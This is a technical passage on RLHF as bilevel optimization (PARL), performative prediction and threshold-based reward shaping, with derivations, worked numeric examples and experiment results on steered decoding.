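Testing a reward model on the outputs it selects can show that it misleads the policy, but only after training. PARL, a framework Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2023, builds this test into the reward model's training objective by making the reward model the leader and the policy the follower. In their 2024 ICLR paper, they called it, to the best of their knowledge, "the first formulation of the RLHF as a bilevel optimization problem".

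### The two levels

PARL was designed for agents that act over many steps, such as robots. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ chooses an action $a$ in a situation $s$, which leads to a new situation, and so on. The resulting sequence is a trajectory, $\tau$, and it corresponds to a language model's response. The reward model scores each step, and $R_\phi(\tau)$ is the total. People compare two trajectories, and the label $b$ is 1 if they prefer the first and 0 if they prefer the second. The loss on one comparison is the Bradley-Terry loss from before:

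$$\ell_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2,b)=-\,b\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-b)\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=R_\phi(\tau_1)-R_\phi(\tau_2)$$

The upper level chooses the reward parameters $\phi$, and the lower level trains the policy:

$$\min_{\phi}\;F(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)},\;b\sim\text{people}}\big[\ell_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2,b)\big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}J(\theta,\phi)$$

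Chakraborty and colleagues write the upper level as maximizing the likelihood of the labels, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Their $J$ is the policy's expected total discounted reward without a KL penalty, but the derivation below also works with one. They assume each reward model has a single best policy.

The reward parameters enter $F$ twice, through the loss on each comparison and through the policy that generates the trajectories being compared. In many bilevel problems, the upper-level parameters affect the loss but not the data used to compute it. For example, tuning a training setting against a validation set changes the model but not the validation data. In PARL, changing the reward model also changes the trajectories used to evaluate it.

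### Deriving the gradient

Let $z=(\tau_1,\tau_2,b)$ be one labelled comparison and $p(z;\phi)$ its probability when the policy is optimal for $\phi$. Then $F(\phi)=\sum_z p(z;\phi)\,\ell_\phi(z)$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla F=\sum_z p(z;\phi)\,\nabla\ell_\phi(z)\;+\;\sum_z \ell_\phi(z)\,\nabla p(z;\phi)$$

The first sum is an average over comparisons, so developers can estimate it by sampling. The second is not yet an average, because $\nabla p$ is not a probability. The log-derivative trick repairs this. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, we can replace $\nabla p$ with $p\,\nabla\log p$:

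$$\nabla F=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ell_\phi(z)\big]}_{\text{fitting term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\phi(z)\,\nabla\log p(z;\phi)\big]}_{\text{response term}}$$

The fitting term is easy to compute. For one comparison it equals $(\sigma(\Delta)-b)\,\nabla\Delta$, so a descent step narrows the score gap $\Delta$ when the reward model is overconfident and widens it when the model is underconfident.

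The response term requires $\nabla\log p$. The probability of a labelled comparison is a product of three kinds of factor: how the environment reacts to each action, how people choose between the two trajectories, and how the policy acts. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The first two kinds do not depend on $\phi$ once the trajectories are given, so their gradients vanish, which leaves

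$$\nabla_\phi\log p=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{t}\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{t}\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta}(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*(\phi)}$$

The second step is the chain rule. The remaining unknown is $d\theta^*/d\phi$, which measures how the best policy moves when the reward changes. No formula for $\theta^*(\phi)$ is available in general, but the implicit function theorem supplies its derivative anyway. At the best policy the slope of $J$ is zero, and this holds for every $\phi$:

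$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*(\phi),\phi)=0$$

Because the left side stays at zero as $\phi$ changes, its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is also zero:

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J+\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\;\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=0\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J$ describes how a change in the reward tilts the policy's objective at the old optimum. The Hessian $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J$ describes how sharply the objective curves there. The same small tilt barely moves the optimum if the peak is sharp, but moves it a long way if the peak is nearly flat.

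We can check the formula on the ferry example. Passengers choose $q$ to maximize $10q-q^2/2-pq$, so their best response satisfies $10-q-p=0$. The derivative of the left side with respect to each of $p$ and $q$ is $-1$, so the formula gives $dq/dp=-(-1)^{-1}(-1)=-1$, which agrees with the demand curve $q=10-p$.

Substituting $d\theta^*/d\phi$ into the response term completes the hypergradient. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) notes that existing methods for computing hypergradients require the follower's reward function. It studies a setting where the leader sees only the follower's behaviour and has to infer the reward from it. RLHF avoids that difficulty because the follower's reward is the leader's own reward model. The harder part is the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every policy parameter. Wang, Lin and colleagues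 (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call it impractical to obtain for large language models.

In one case no matrix inversion is necessary. If a KL penalty applies and the policy can represent any distribution, differentiating the closed form for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\partial r(x,y')}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbf{1}[y=y']-\pi^*(y'\mid x)\Big)$$

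where $\mathbf{1}[y=y']$ is 1 if the two responses are the same and 0 otherwise. Raising one response's score makes it more likely and every other response less likely. For a given policy, halving $\beta$ doubles the effect, so anticipation matters more when the penalty is weak.

### What iterated RLHF leaves out

Iterated RLHF already uses the fitting term whenever it refits the reward model, but it has no response term because it treats the comparisons as fixed.

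Chakraborty and colleagues say that existing RLHF lacks two things: the policy's sensitivity to the reward, and an average over trajectories from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. The second claim is too strong for iterated RLHF. If the policy is trained to convergence and then generates all the trajectories to be compared, the reward model's refit starts with exactly that average. The comparisons become outdated as the reward model changes, and mixing old comparisons with new ones matches the average only partly. More frequent sampling can narrow this gap, but it cannot account for the policy's sensitivity to the reward.

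The response term becomes easier to interpret after a small change. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla\log p$ is zero. We can therefore subtract the average loss $F$ from each comparison's loss without changing the result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\phi(z)\,\nabla\log p\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_\phi(z)-F)\,\nabla\log p\big]$$

Taken alone, a descent step along this term changes the reward so that the retrained policy produces fewer comparisons with above-average loss. If the loss is high because the reward model misjudges those trajectories, the step moves the policy away from them. But the loss can also be high because people disagree about which trajectory is better.

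### Stable and optimal points

The same pair of terms appears in research on predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for such cases. A model with parameters $\phi$ induces a distribution of data, $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$, and its performative risk is its average loss on those data. In PARL, the model is the reward model, the induced data are labelled comparisons of outputs from the policy trained on it, and the performative risk is $F(\phi)$. Gauthier and colleagues also connect RLHF with performative prediction, but they treat the policy as the model whose deployment changes the data.

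The framework distinguishes two solutions:

$$\phi_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell_\phi(z)\big],\qquad \phi_{\text{optimal}}\in\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell_\phi(z)\big]$$

A stable model is the best one for the data it induces, so refitting it to those data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it induces. In PARL's terms, the fitting term is zero at a stable point, while the fitting and response terms sum to zero at an optimal point. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model, even if a different model would do better. They describe the optimum as a Stackelberg equilibrium.

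An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can differ. A coin carries a mark, $x=+1$ or $x=-1$. A model with one parameter, $\theta$, predicts a chance of heads of $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The true chance is $\tfrac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)x$, so the prediction pulls the coin towards itself with strength $\varepsilon$. The average squared error splits into the coin's own randomness and the model's mistake:

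$$\underbrace{\tfrac14-(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)^2}_{\text{randomness}}+\underbrace{(\mu+\varepsilon\theta-\theta)^2}_{\text{mistake}}=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

Retraining treats the coin's current bias as fixed, so it can reduce only the mistake. It sets $\theta$ to $\mu+\varepsilon\theta$ each time and settles at $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. Minimizing the whole expression gives $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ instead. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the results for a coin marked $+1$ are:

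| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Randomness | Mistake | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The stable model predicts the coin's bias exactly, while the optimal model overstates it. Overstating the bias makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error.

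Retraining can also fail to settle on one prediction. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and each prediction is as wrong as possible. Predicting one half would limit the squared error to a quarter.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with at least a minimum curvature) and the data change little enough when the model changes. The flatter the loss, the less the data can change. They also proved that under similar conditions, every stable point is close to every optimal one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that without such conditions, stable solutions can be far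 from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the same convergence condition and notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any assumption fails. Neural reward models do not generally have a strongly convex loss, and a policy trained with a weak KL penalty changes a lot when the reward changes. These results therefore give little reason to expect that iterated RLHF will converge, or that it will do so near the bilevel optimum.

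*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) splits the gradient of performative risk into two parts, much as PARL does. Its algorithm begins with ordinary retraining steps, which follow only the first part, and then adds an estimate of the second. It has to learn from experience how the data react, whereas PARL can derive the reaction from the policy's training objective.

### Predictable labels and good behaviour

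A model can lower performative risk by fitting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the data to a distribution that is easier to predict, which they call steering. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) observe that a firm that optimizes performative risk can "steer the population towards more predictable behavior". They also show that the possible gain is small if the firm cannot change people's behaviour much. A policy in RLHF is far easier to steer than a population because it is trained to follow the reward model.

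PARL's loss leaves room for the same kind of steering. Suppose people prefer the first trajectory in a pair with probability $p$, and the reward model predicts $q$. The expected loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=\underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{prediction error}}$$

Even a reward model that predicts people's preferences perfectly has some loss when people disagree. The loss is 0.673 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) if they split 60/40 and 0.199 if they split 95/5. When the comparisons are fixed, as in the sequential pipeline, the average of this remaining loss is constant and doesn't affect the fit. In PARL it depends on the policy and hence on $\phi$, so training can lower the loss by changing $\phi$ to produce a policy whose outputs are easy to rank.

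A policy can produce trajectories that are easy to rank without being a good policy. Both trajectories in a PARL comparison come from the same policy. If that policy always performs equally well, people can only choose between them at random, and each pair has a loss of at least $\log 2=0.693$. A policy that is excellent half the time and terrible the other half has a lower loss, because half of its pairs are easy to rank.

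A small calculation shows how this can distort the reward. Suppose there are many good responses, all worth 3 to people, and many bad ones, all worth 0. The reference policy gives each kind half the time, and $\beta=1$. The reward model has one parameter, the gap $g$ between its scores for good and bad responses. There are unlimited labels, so nothing prevents it from learning the true gap of 3. The trained policy gives a good response with probability $\sigma(g)$, which leads to these results:

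| Method | Fitted gap | Good responses | Average loss | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | 3.00 | 95% | 0.648 | 2.86 |
| PARL's objective | 1.16 | 76% | 0.560 | 2.28 |

Iterated RLHF converges to the true gap. There, the fitting term is zero, but the response term still pushes the gap down. A smaller gap makes the reward model underconfident, but it also makes the policy give more bad responses, so more pairs contain one good response and one bad one. These pairs are easier, so the optimum of PARL's objective has a gap smaller than the true one, even though the reward model's predictions are worse there. The gap that iterated RLHF converges to is therefore better for people than the one that optimizes PARL's objective.

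This example has no errors for anticipation to correct, so the table uses the earlier example with responses A, B and C, where the reward model overrates C, a worthless response. The table gives the derivative of PARL's objective with respect to C's score, for a moderate error and a severe one. A positive derivative means that a descent step correctly lowers the score.

| C's score (true value 0) | Share of C in the policy's output | Fitting term | Response term | Sum |
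|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 87% | +0.19 | −0.76 | −0.57 |

When C scores 4, the response term helps lower its score. Comparisons of C with A or B have a high loss because the reward model confidently and wrongly ranks C higher, and lowering C's score makes the policy produce fewer of these comparisons. The two terms together push C's score down more than twice as strongly as the fitting term alone.

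When C scores 8, the response term reverses the correction. The policy now gives C so often that the quickest way to reduce comparisons with A or B is to raise C's score further, so that the policy stops giving A and B. In the limit, every comparison is between one C and another, the loss falls to 0.693, and the policy is worthless. The objective is slightly lower, at 0.641, when C has its true score, but gradient descent will not reach that score from any starting score above about 6.6. Perdomo and colleagues had warned more generally that performative risk can be non-convex even when the underlying loss is convex.

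The reversal at 8 depends on comparisons between two responses of the same kind. If developers discarded these comparisons, the objective would lower C's score in this example too. Pairs of identical responses are easy to discard, but a policy that has learned one trick usually expresses it in many ways, and a simple duplicate filter would miss pairs that express the same trick differently.

PARL's lower level has no KL penalty, which can make the problem more extreme. Suppose the environment is deterministic, every trajectory starts from the same state, and both levels add up rewards in the same way. Every trajectory of an exactly optimal policy then has the highest possible total reward, so the reward model predicts even odds for every pair. The loss is 0.693 whatever the reward parameters are, and the objective contains no information about what people prefer. In practice, Chakraborty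 and colleagues train the policy for a limited number of steps, which generally leaves enough randomness for the comparisons to be informative.

These calculations show that a lower value of PARL's objective is not evidence of a better policy. They follow from PARL's formula and don't show how often real training behaves this way, and Chakraborty and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in simulated control tasks. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes a similar tension between accurate forecasts and good outcomes for decision-makers whose predictions affect people, and proposes predictors that can serve many objectives at once. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a predictor can be almost perfectly calibrated and still have a needlessly high performative risk because it does not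 steer outcomes. Whether steering is desirable depends on whether the loss measures something people care about, and in PARL's version of RLHF the loss measures only how well the reward model predicts people's choices.

### Changing what the upper level measures

The best reply to this objection is that PARL does not require the upper level to predict labels. In its general form, the upper level maximizes

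$$G(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[U_\phi(\tau)\big]+Z(\phi)$$

where $U_\phi$ is any measure of a trajectory's quality and $Z$ is a regularizer, a term that depends directly on the reward parameters. RLHF is the special case in which the likelihood of people's labels takes the place of $U_\phi$ and $Z$ is absent.

Chakraborty and colleagues give examples with other objectives. In one, a robot arm learns to carry parts to a workbench, and the designer positions the bench so that the trained arm uses as little energy as possible. In another, households decide how much to work and buy, and a government sets taxes to maximize social welfare, knowing that households will adjust. The upper level here measures something the designer or government wants, so making predictions easier doesn't in itself improve the score. But this requires a formula for energy use or welfare, and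 developers use RLHF largely because they have no such formula for how good an answer is.

The regularizer can help when only labels are available. For example, $Z$ can be minus the ordinary loss on a fixed set of comparisons, which the policy cannot influence. In the example with good and bad responses, giving this loss on good-bad pairs the same weight as PARL's own loss raises the fitted gap from 1.16 to about 2.1. The trained policy then gives good responses 89% of the time instead of 76%. A heavier weight would bring the gap closer to 3 but also weaken the response term where it is useful.

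Developers could also remove the disagreement from the loss. If several people label each pair, their split gives an estimate of $p$, and subtracting the disagreement leaves only the prediction error. Pairs that are merely easy to rank then no longer lower the loss, and the true gap of 3 becomes an optimum. This requires many more labels. It also does not prevent the collapse onto C, because a reward model has almost no prediction error when every pair contains two responses of the same kind.

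Wang and colleagues keep the reward model as leader and the policy as follower but change the objective, choosing the reward that maximizes the user's expected utility under the trained policy. This avoids the incentive to make labels predictable if the leader already has a reliable estimate of that utility.

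## Should the reward model report the user's preferences as they are?

Wang and colleagues argue that training a policy directly on an estimate of what the user values gives the user less utility than they could get when a KL penalty ties the policy to a reference model, because the penalty preserves the reference model's tendencies even where the user dislikes them. In their Stackelberg game, the leader knows the user's utility $u$ and chooses a reward $r$ between 0 and a bound $B$ to maximize the expected value of $u$ under the trained policy.

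### An exaggerated reward

In their example, a language model answers a political question in one of two ways. The reference policy gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and $\beta=1$. The closed form for the best policy gives these results, with the KL divergence from the reference policy added:

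| Reward for the left-leaning and neutral answers | Neutral answers | User's utility | KL divergence | Utility minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 10% | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Honest: 1 and 2 | 23% | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| Exaggerated: 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

When the reward model reports the user's preferences as they are, the policy still mostly gives the answer the user likes less. Tripling the gap between the two answers' rewards raises the user's utility from 1.23 to 1.69.

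The argument depends on what the penalty represents. Training on the honest reward produces, by definition, the policy with the highest utility minus penalty, as the last column shows. If moving away from the reference policy harms the user by exactly the amount of the penalty, honest reporting is optimal. Wang and colleagues instead treat the penalty as a feature of the training procedure, and their leader controls the distance from the reference policy through $B$. Moving away does some harm, since the model's fluency comes from the reference policy, but developers usually choose $\beta$ by trial and error rather than by measuring that harm.

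With only two responses, exaggerating the reward has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The policy depends on the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so the unexaggerated reward with $\beta=1/3$ would produce the same 69%. The two remedies are no longer equivalent when there are more responses.

### The hypergradient and the threshold

For a fixed prompt, let $\pi_r$ be the policy trained on reward $r$ and $U(r)=\sum_{y'}\pi_r(y')\,u(y')$ the user's expected utility. The earlier derivative of the KL-regularized policy shows how the probability of each response $y'$ changes when the reward of $y$ rises. Multiplying each change by $u(y')$ and adding up over all responses gives the leader's hypergradient:

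$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial r(y)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\pi_r(y)\,u(y)-\pi_r(y)\sum_{y'}\pi_r(y')\,u(y')\Big)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_r(y)\Big(u(y)-U(r)\Big)$$

Raising a response's reward helps the user if the response is better than the policy's current average and hurts if it is worse. The effect is larger for responses that the policy gives often.

Nothing in this formula makes the honest reward optimal. In the example, the derivative for the neutral answer at the honest reward is $0.23\times(2-1.23)=0.18$, so the leader gains by raising that reward above the answer's true value. The derivative stays positive however high the reward goes, because the neutral answer is always better than an average that includes some left-leaning answers, so the leader raises the reward until it reaches the bound.

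The same reasoning applies to every response. If its utility lies above the average, its reward should rise to $B$, and if it lies below, its reward should fall to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward therefore has a threshold $m^*$:

$$r^*(y)=\begin{cases}B & \text{if } u(y)>m^*\\ 0 & \text{if } u(y)<m^*\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad m^*=U(r^*)$$

A response at the threshold may get any reward in the range. The threshold must equal the trained policy's average utility, because the hypergradient compares each response with that average.

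The trained policy's utility is a weighted average of $u$, in which each response has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The leader can therefore multiply each original weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ by any factor from 1 to $k=e^{B/\beta}$. The average is highest when every response with utility above it gets the factor $k$ and every response with utility below it gets the factor 1.

Rewarding only the best response is generally not enough. Wang and colleagues compare this approach with a smoothed version of the threshold reward in an example with five responses, $B=2$ and $\beta=1$. Rewarding only the best response gives a utility of 1.06, because the reference policy almost never produces it. The smoothed threshold reward gives 1.39, because it also rewards good responses that the reference policy already produces often.

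The theorem does not show that threshold rewards make the best use of a KL budget. Among all policies at a given KL divergence from the reference policy, the one with the highest utility is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta'}$ for some $\beta'$. The honest reward produces this policy when developers tune the penalty. The threshold reward maximizes utility under a different limit, which lets training change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most $k$. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether the average departure from the reference policy or the largest change in odds better measures the danger. The limit on odds has an advantage when a rare response is overrated, because it directly caps how much training can raise that response's probability.

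### Finding the threshold

The threshold depends on the trained policy, which depends on the threshold. Wang and colleagues break the circle with a function that only needs outputs from the reference policy:

$$F(m)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,(u(y)-m)\big],\qquad w(y)=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } u(y)\ge m\\ 1 & \text{if } u(y)<m\end{cases}$$

Up to a positive factor, $F(m)$ is the utility achieved with threshold $m$, minus $m$. It falls steadily as $m$ rises, so it equals zero at exactly one point, the best threshold. Bisection finds that point by repeatedly halving an interval. In the political example with $B=3$, $k$ is about 20. $F$ is 0.55 at $m=1.5$ and −0.17 at $m=1.75$, so the best threshold lies between them, and further halving leads to 1.69. For a language model, a sample of responses from the reference policy replaces the exact average.

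A hard threshold reacts badly to small errors, since a slight change in an estimated utility near $m^*$ can move the reward from 0 to $B$. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly use a smooth version,

$$r_\alpha(y)=B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(u(y)-m^*)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the reward rises. At $\alpha=0$ every response gets $B/2$ and the policy stays at the reference. As $\alpha$ grows, the reward approaches the hard threshold. If the utility lies between 0 and $B$, some value of $\alpha$ does at least as well for the user as the honest reward, because the honest reward was one of the leader's options all along.

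The experiments depart from the theorem in two ways. Wang and colleagues shrink the bound for prompts whose sampled responses have similar scores, so that shaping does not magnify trivial differences. They also clip $k$ at 2 when computing the threshold, to keep the calculation stable. Clipping can change the threshold substantially. If the utilities of the reference policy's outputs are normally distributed, with $B=10$ and $\beta=2$, the exact threshold is about 1.85 standard deviations above the reference policy's average, but clipping lowers it to 0.28 above.

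### When the estimated utility is wrong

The theorem assumes that the leader knows $u$. In practice, $u$ is a reward model fitted to preference data, and the leader's objective does not account for errors in $u$. Only the bound on the rewards limits the harm these errors can do. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, training can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{B/\beta}$. With $B=2$ and $\beta=1$, that factor is 7.4, so a response that starts at 1% cannot exceed 7.4%.

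The earlier example in which the reward model gives a worthless answer an 8 shows how much depends on this choice. That answer has a reference probability of 0.01, while a fair answer (true utility 1) and a good one (2) are common and have correct scores. With $\beta=1$, three ways of bounding the reward lead to these true utilities, compared with 1.38 for the reference policy:

| Bound $B$ | Scores cut off at $B$ | Exact threshold reward | Threshold computed with $k$ clipped at 2 |
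|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.95 |

With a bound of 2, the exact threshold reward does better than training on the correct utilities unchanged, which would give 1.63. It fails abruptly when the bound exceeds about 2.3. The worthless answer then lifts the policy's estimated utility above 2, so the good answer falls below the threshold and loses its reward. At a bound of 8, the shaped reward does even more harm than the unshaped scores, because the leader optimizes more strongly for the same error.

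Clipping $k$ keeps the threshold at 1.66 in this example, so the good answer always gets the full reward. The worthless answer gets it too, so the good answer remains 39 times as common, as it was before training. Clipping is a shortcut meant for numerical stability, but here it also makes the method safer than the theorem's solution. It would not help against a flaw that is already common in the reference policy's answers and that the reward model scores highly.

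Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a bound using ARGS, which steers a model as it writes without changing its parameters. At each step, ARGS takes the most likely next tokens, scores each one with the reward model as if the response ended there, and adds that score, divided by $\beta$, to the token's log-probability. As they increased $1/\beta$ from 0.5 to 2, the average reward-model score rose, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as good as the unsteered one fell below 40%, so reward overoptimization occurred without any training. When they capped each token's reward at 2, this share did not decline, although the reward-model scores were lower.

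Their theoretical guarantee for such methods is much weaker than this result. It limits the KL divergence to $TB/\beta$ for a response of $T$ tokens, because it applies to each token separately. With 128 tokens, $B=15$ and $\beta=2$, which are among the settings they used, the limit is 960 nats. A policy that always gives the same one-in-a-million response has a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats.

### Experiments with steered decoding

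The main experiments also steer models during generation. Besides ARGS, Wang and colleagues use controlled decoding, which trains a small network to predict, from an unfinished response, the reward the finished one will receive. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts to train it. With controlled decoding, shaping changes the rewards in these training data, so it adds no work during generation. With ARGS, shaping adds about 0.03 seconds to a response that takes 14 seconds.

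The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistance, and SHP, a collection of Reddit questions. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and public reward models from the Skywork series stood in for the user's utility. The researchers compared the shaped reward with the plain reward and two simple rescalings. One rescaling stretches the sampled scores to fill the range from 0 to $B$, and the other subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. These are the average reward-model scores on 1,000 test prompts:

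| Model, prompts and decoding method | No steering | Plain reward | Rescaled to a range | Standardized | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
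| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

The shaped reward has the highest score in every row, while measures of diversity and coherence stay about the same. The table omits controlled decoding for Llama because it brought no real improvement there even with the plain reward. A smaller test with Gemma-2-27B produced the same ranking, with scores of −6.31 for the shaped reward, −6.48 for the best alternative and −6.80 for the plain reward.

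The comparison was fair to the plain reward in one respect, because Wang and colleagues chose the $\beta$ that worked best for it and used that value for every method. But the shaped reward had two more settings to tune, $B$ and $\alpha$. On HH-RLHF, ARGS with the settings chosen for controlled decoding scored 3.24, which only matched the best alternative. On SHP, using these settings did not lower its score.

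These scores show that shaping optimizes a given reward model more effectively. Since the same reward model guided the decoding and graded the output, they don't establish that people would prefer the results. As an independent check, GPT-4 rated pairs of answers to 300 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Answers produced with the shaped reward won or tied in 66.8% of comparisons against the plain reward, 69.6% against the range rescaling and 66.7% against standardization. The individual results ranged from 59.3% to 76.0%.

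Because the win-tie rate counts ties as successes, two equally good methods that sometimes tie would each score above 50%. If they tied in a third of comparisons, each would score 67%. Wang and colleagues report only the combined figure, so the results rule out frequent losses but do not show that wins outnumber losses.

The ablations remove parts of the method and use Qwen on the SHP prompts. Cutting off the plain reward at $B$ without a threshold gave 3.29 with ARGS and 2.96 with controlled decoding, where the plain reward had done better. A smooth threshold at the sample's average score gave 3.30 and 3.18 respectively, compared with 3.40 and 3.37 for the full method. The threshold's position seems to account for more of the gain than having a threshold at all, which is a little surprising because clipping can keep the threshold close to the average. The comparison has no error bars, so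 some of the difference may be due to chance.

In another check, one reward model guided the decoding and a different one graded the results:

| Guide | Grader | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The gain carries over in all three cases but almost disappears in the last. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen rank 40% of response pairs differently, and they agree on the best of ten responses for only 20% of prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama disagree on 31% of pairs. The more the guide's preferences differ from the grader's, the less the grader's scores improve when a method optimizes more strongly for the guide's preferences. The same should hold when the grader is a person.

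Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the scores that guided ARGS, and the shaped reward's result on HH-RLHF fell only from 3.33 to 3.31. This is a mild test, because such noise does not cause overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' calculation. None of these experiments trains a policy. Wang and colleagues suggest using the shaped reward in reinforcement learning but leave it to future work.

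### The optimal reward problem

Reinforcement learning researchers had asked the same question about much simpler agents. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed that an agent with limited abilities should often pursue a different reward from its designer's. The agent maximizes whatever reward it receives as well as its limitations allow, and the optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads it to do best by the designer's objective. This problem has the same structure as the game of Wang and colleagues, with the agent's limitations in place of the KL penalty.

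Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, where a worm appeared at the end of one corridor at a time. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm could be up to eight steps away. With the designer's reward of one point per worm, a bird that could not plan far enough ahead to reach the worm had no reason to prefer any direction. Adding a bonus for actions that the bird had not tried recently in the same place made it search systematically. With the best bonus, some birds did as well as birds that used the designer's reward and planned two steps further ahead.

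The bonus didn't help a bird that didn't plan at all, since it moved at random whatever the reward, or a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, since it already acted optimally. Similarly, in the political example, exaggerating the reward helps most when the KL penalty is intermediate. With $\beta=0.1$, the honest reward already achieves 2.00, the maximum to two decimals. With $\beta=10$, the honest and exaggerated rewards achieve 1.11 and 1.13, because neither moves the policy much.

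In a harder version, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. The designer's own reward then led to about 0.00001 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for moving at random. The best alternative reward achieved 0.075, and an agent that tracked the worm's possible locations achieved 0.115. Giving an agent the designer's own reward can therefore be worse than giving it no reward when the agent's model of its world is wrong.

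In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues state the problem in terms of evolution, with an animal's reproductive success, or fitness, in place of the designer's objective. The optimal reward is the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Fitness itself is one of the rewards considered, so the optimal reward does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly. For the same reason, the honest reward cannot beat the best reward within the leader's bound.

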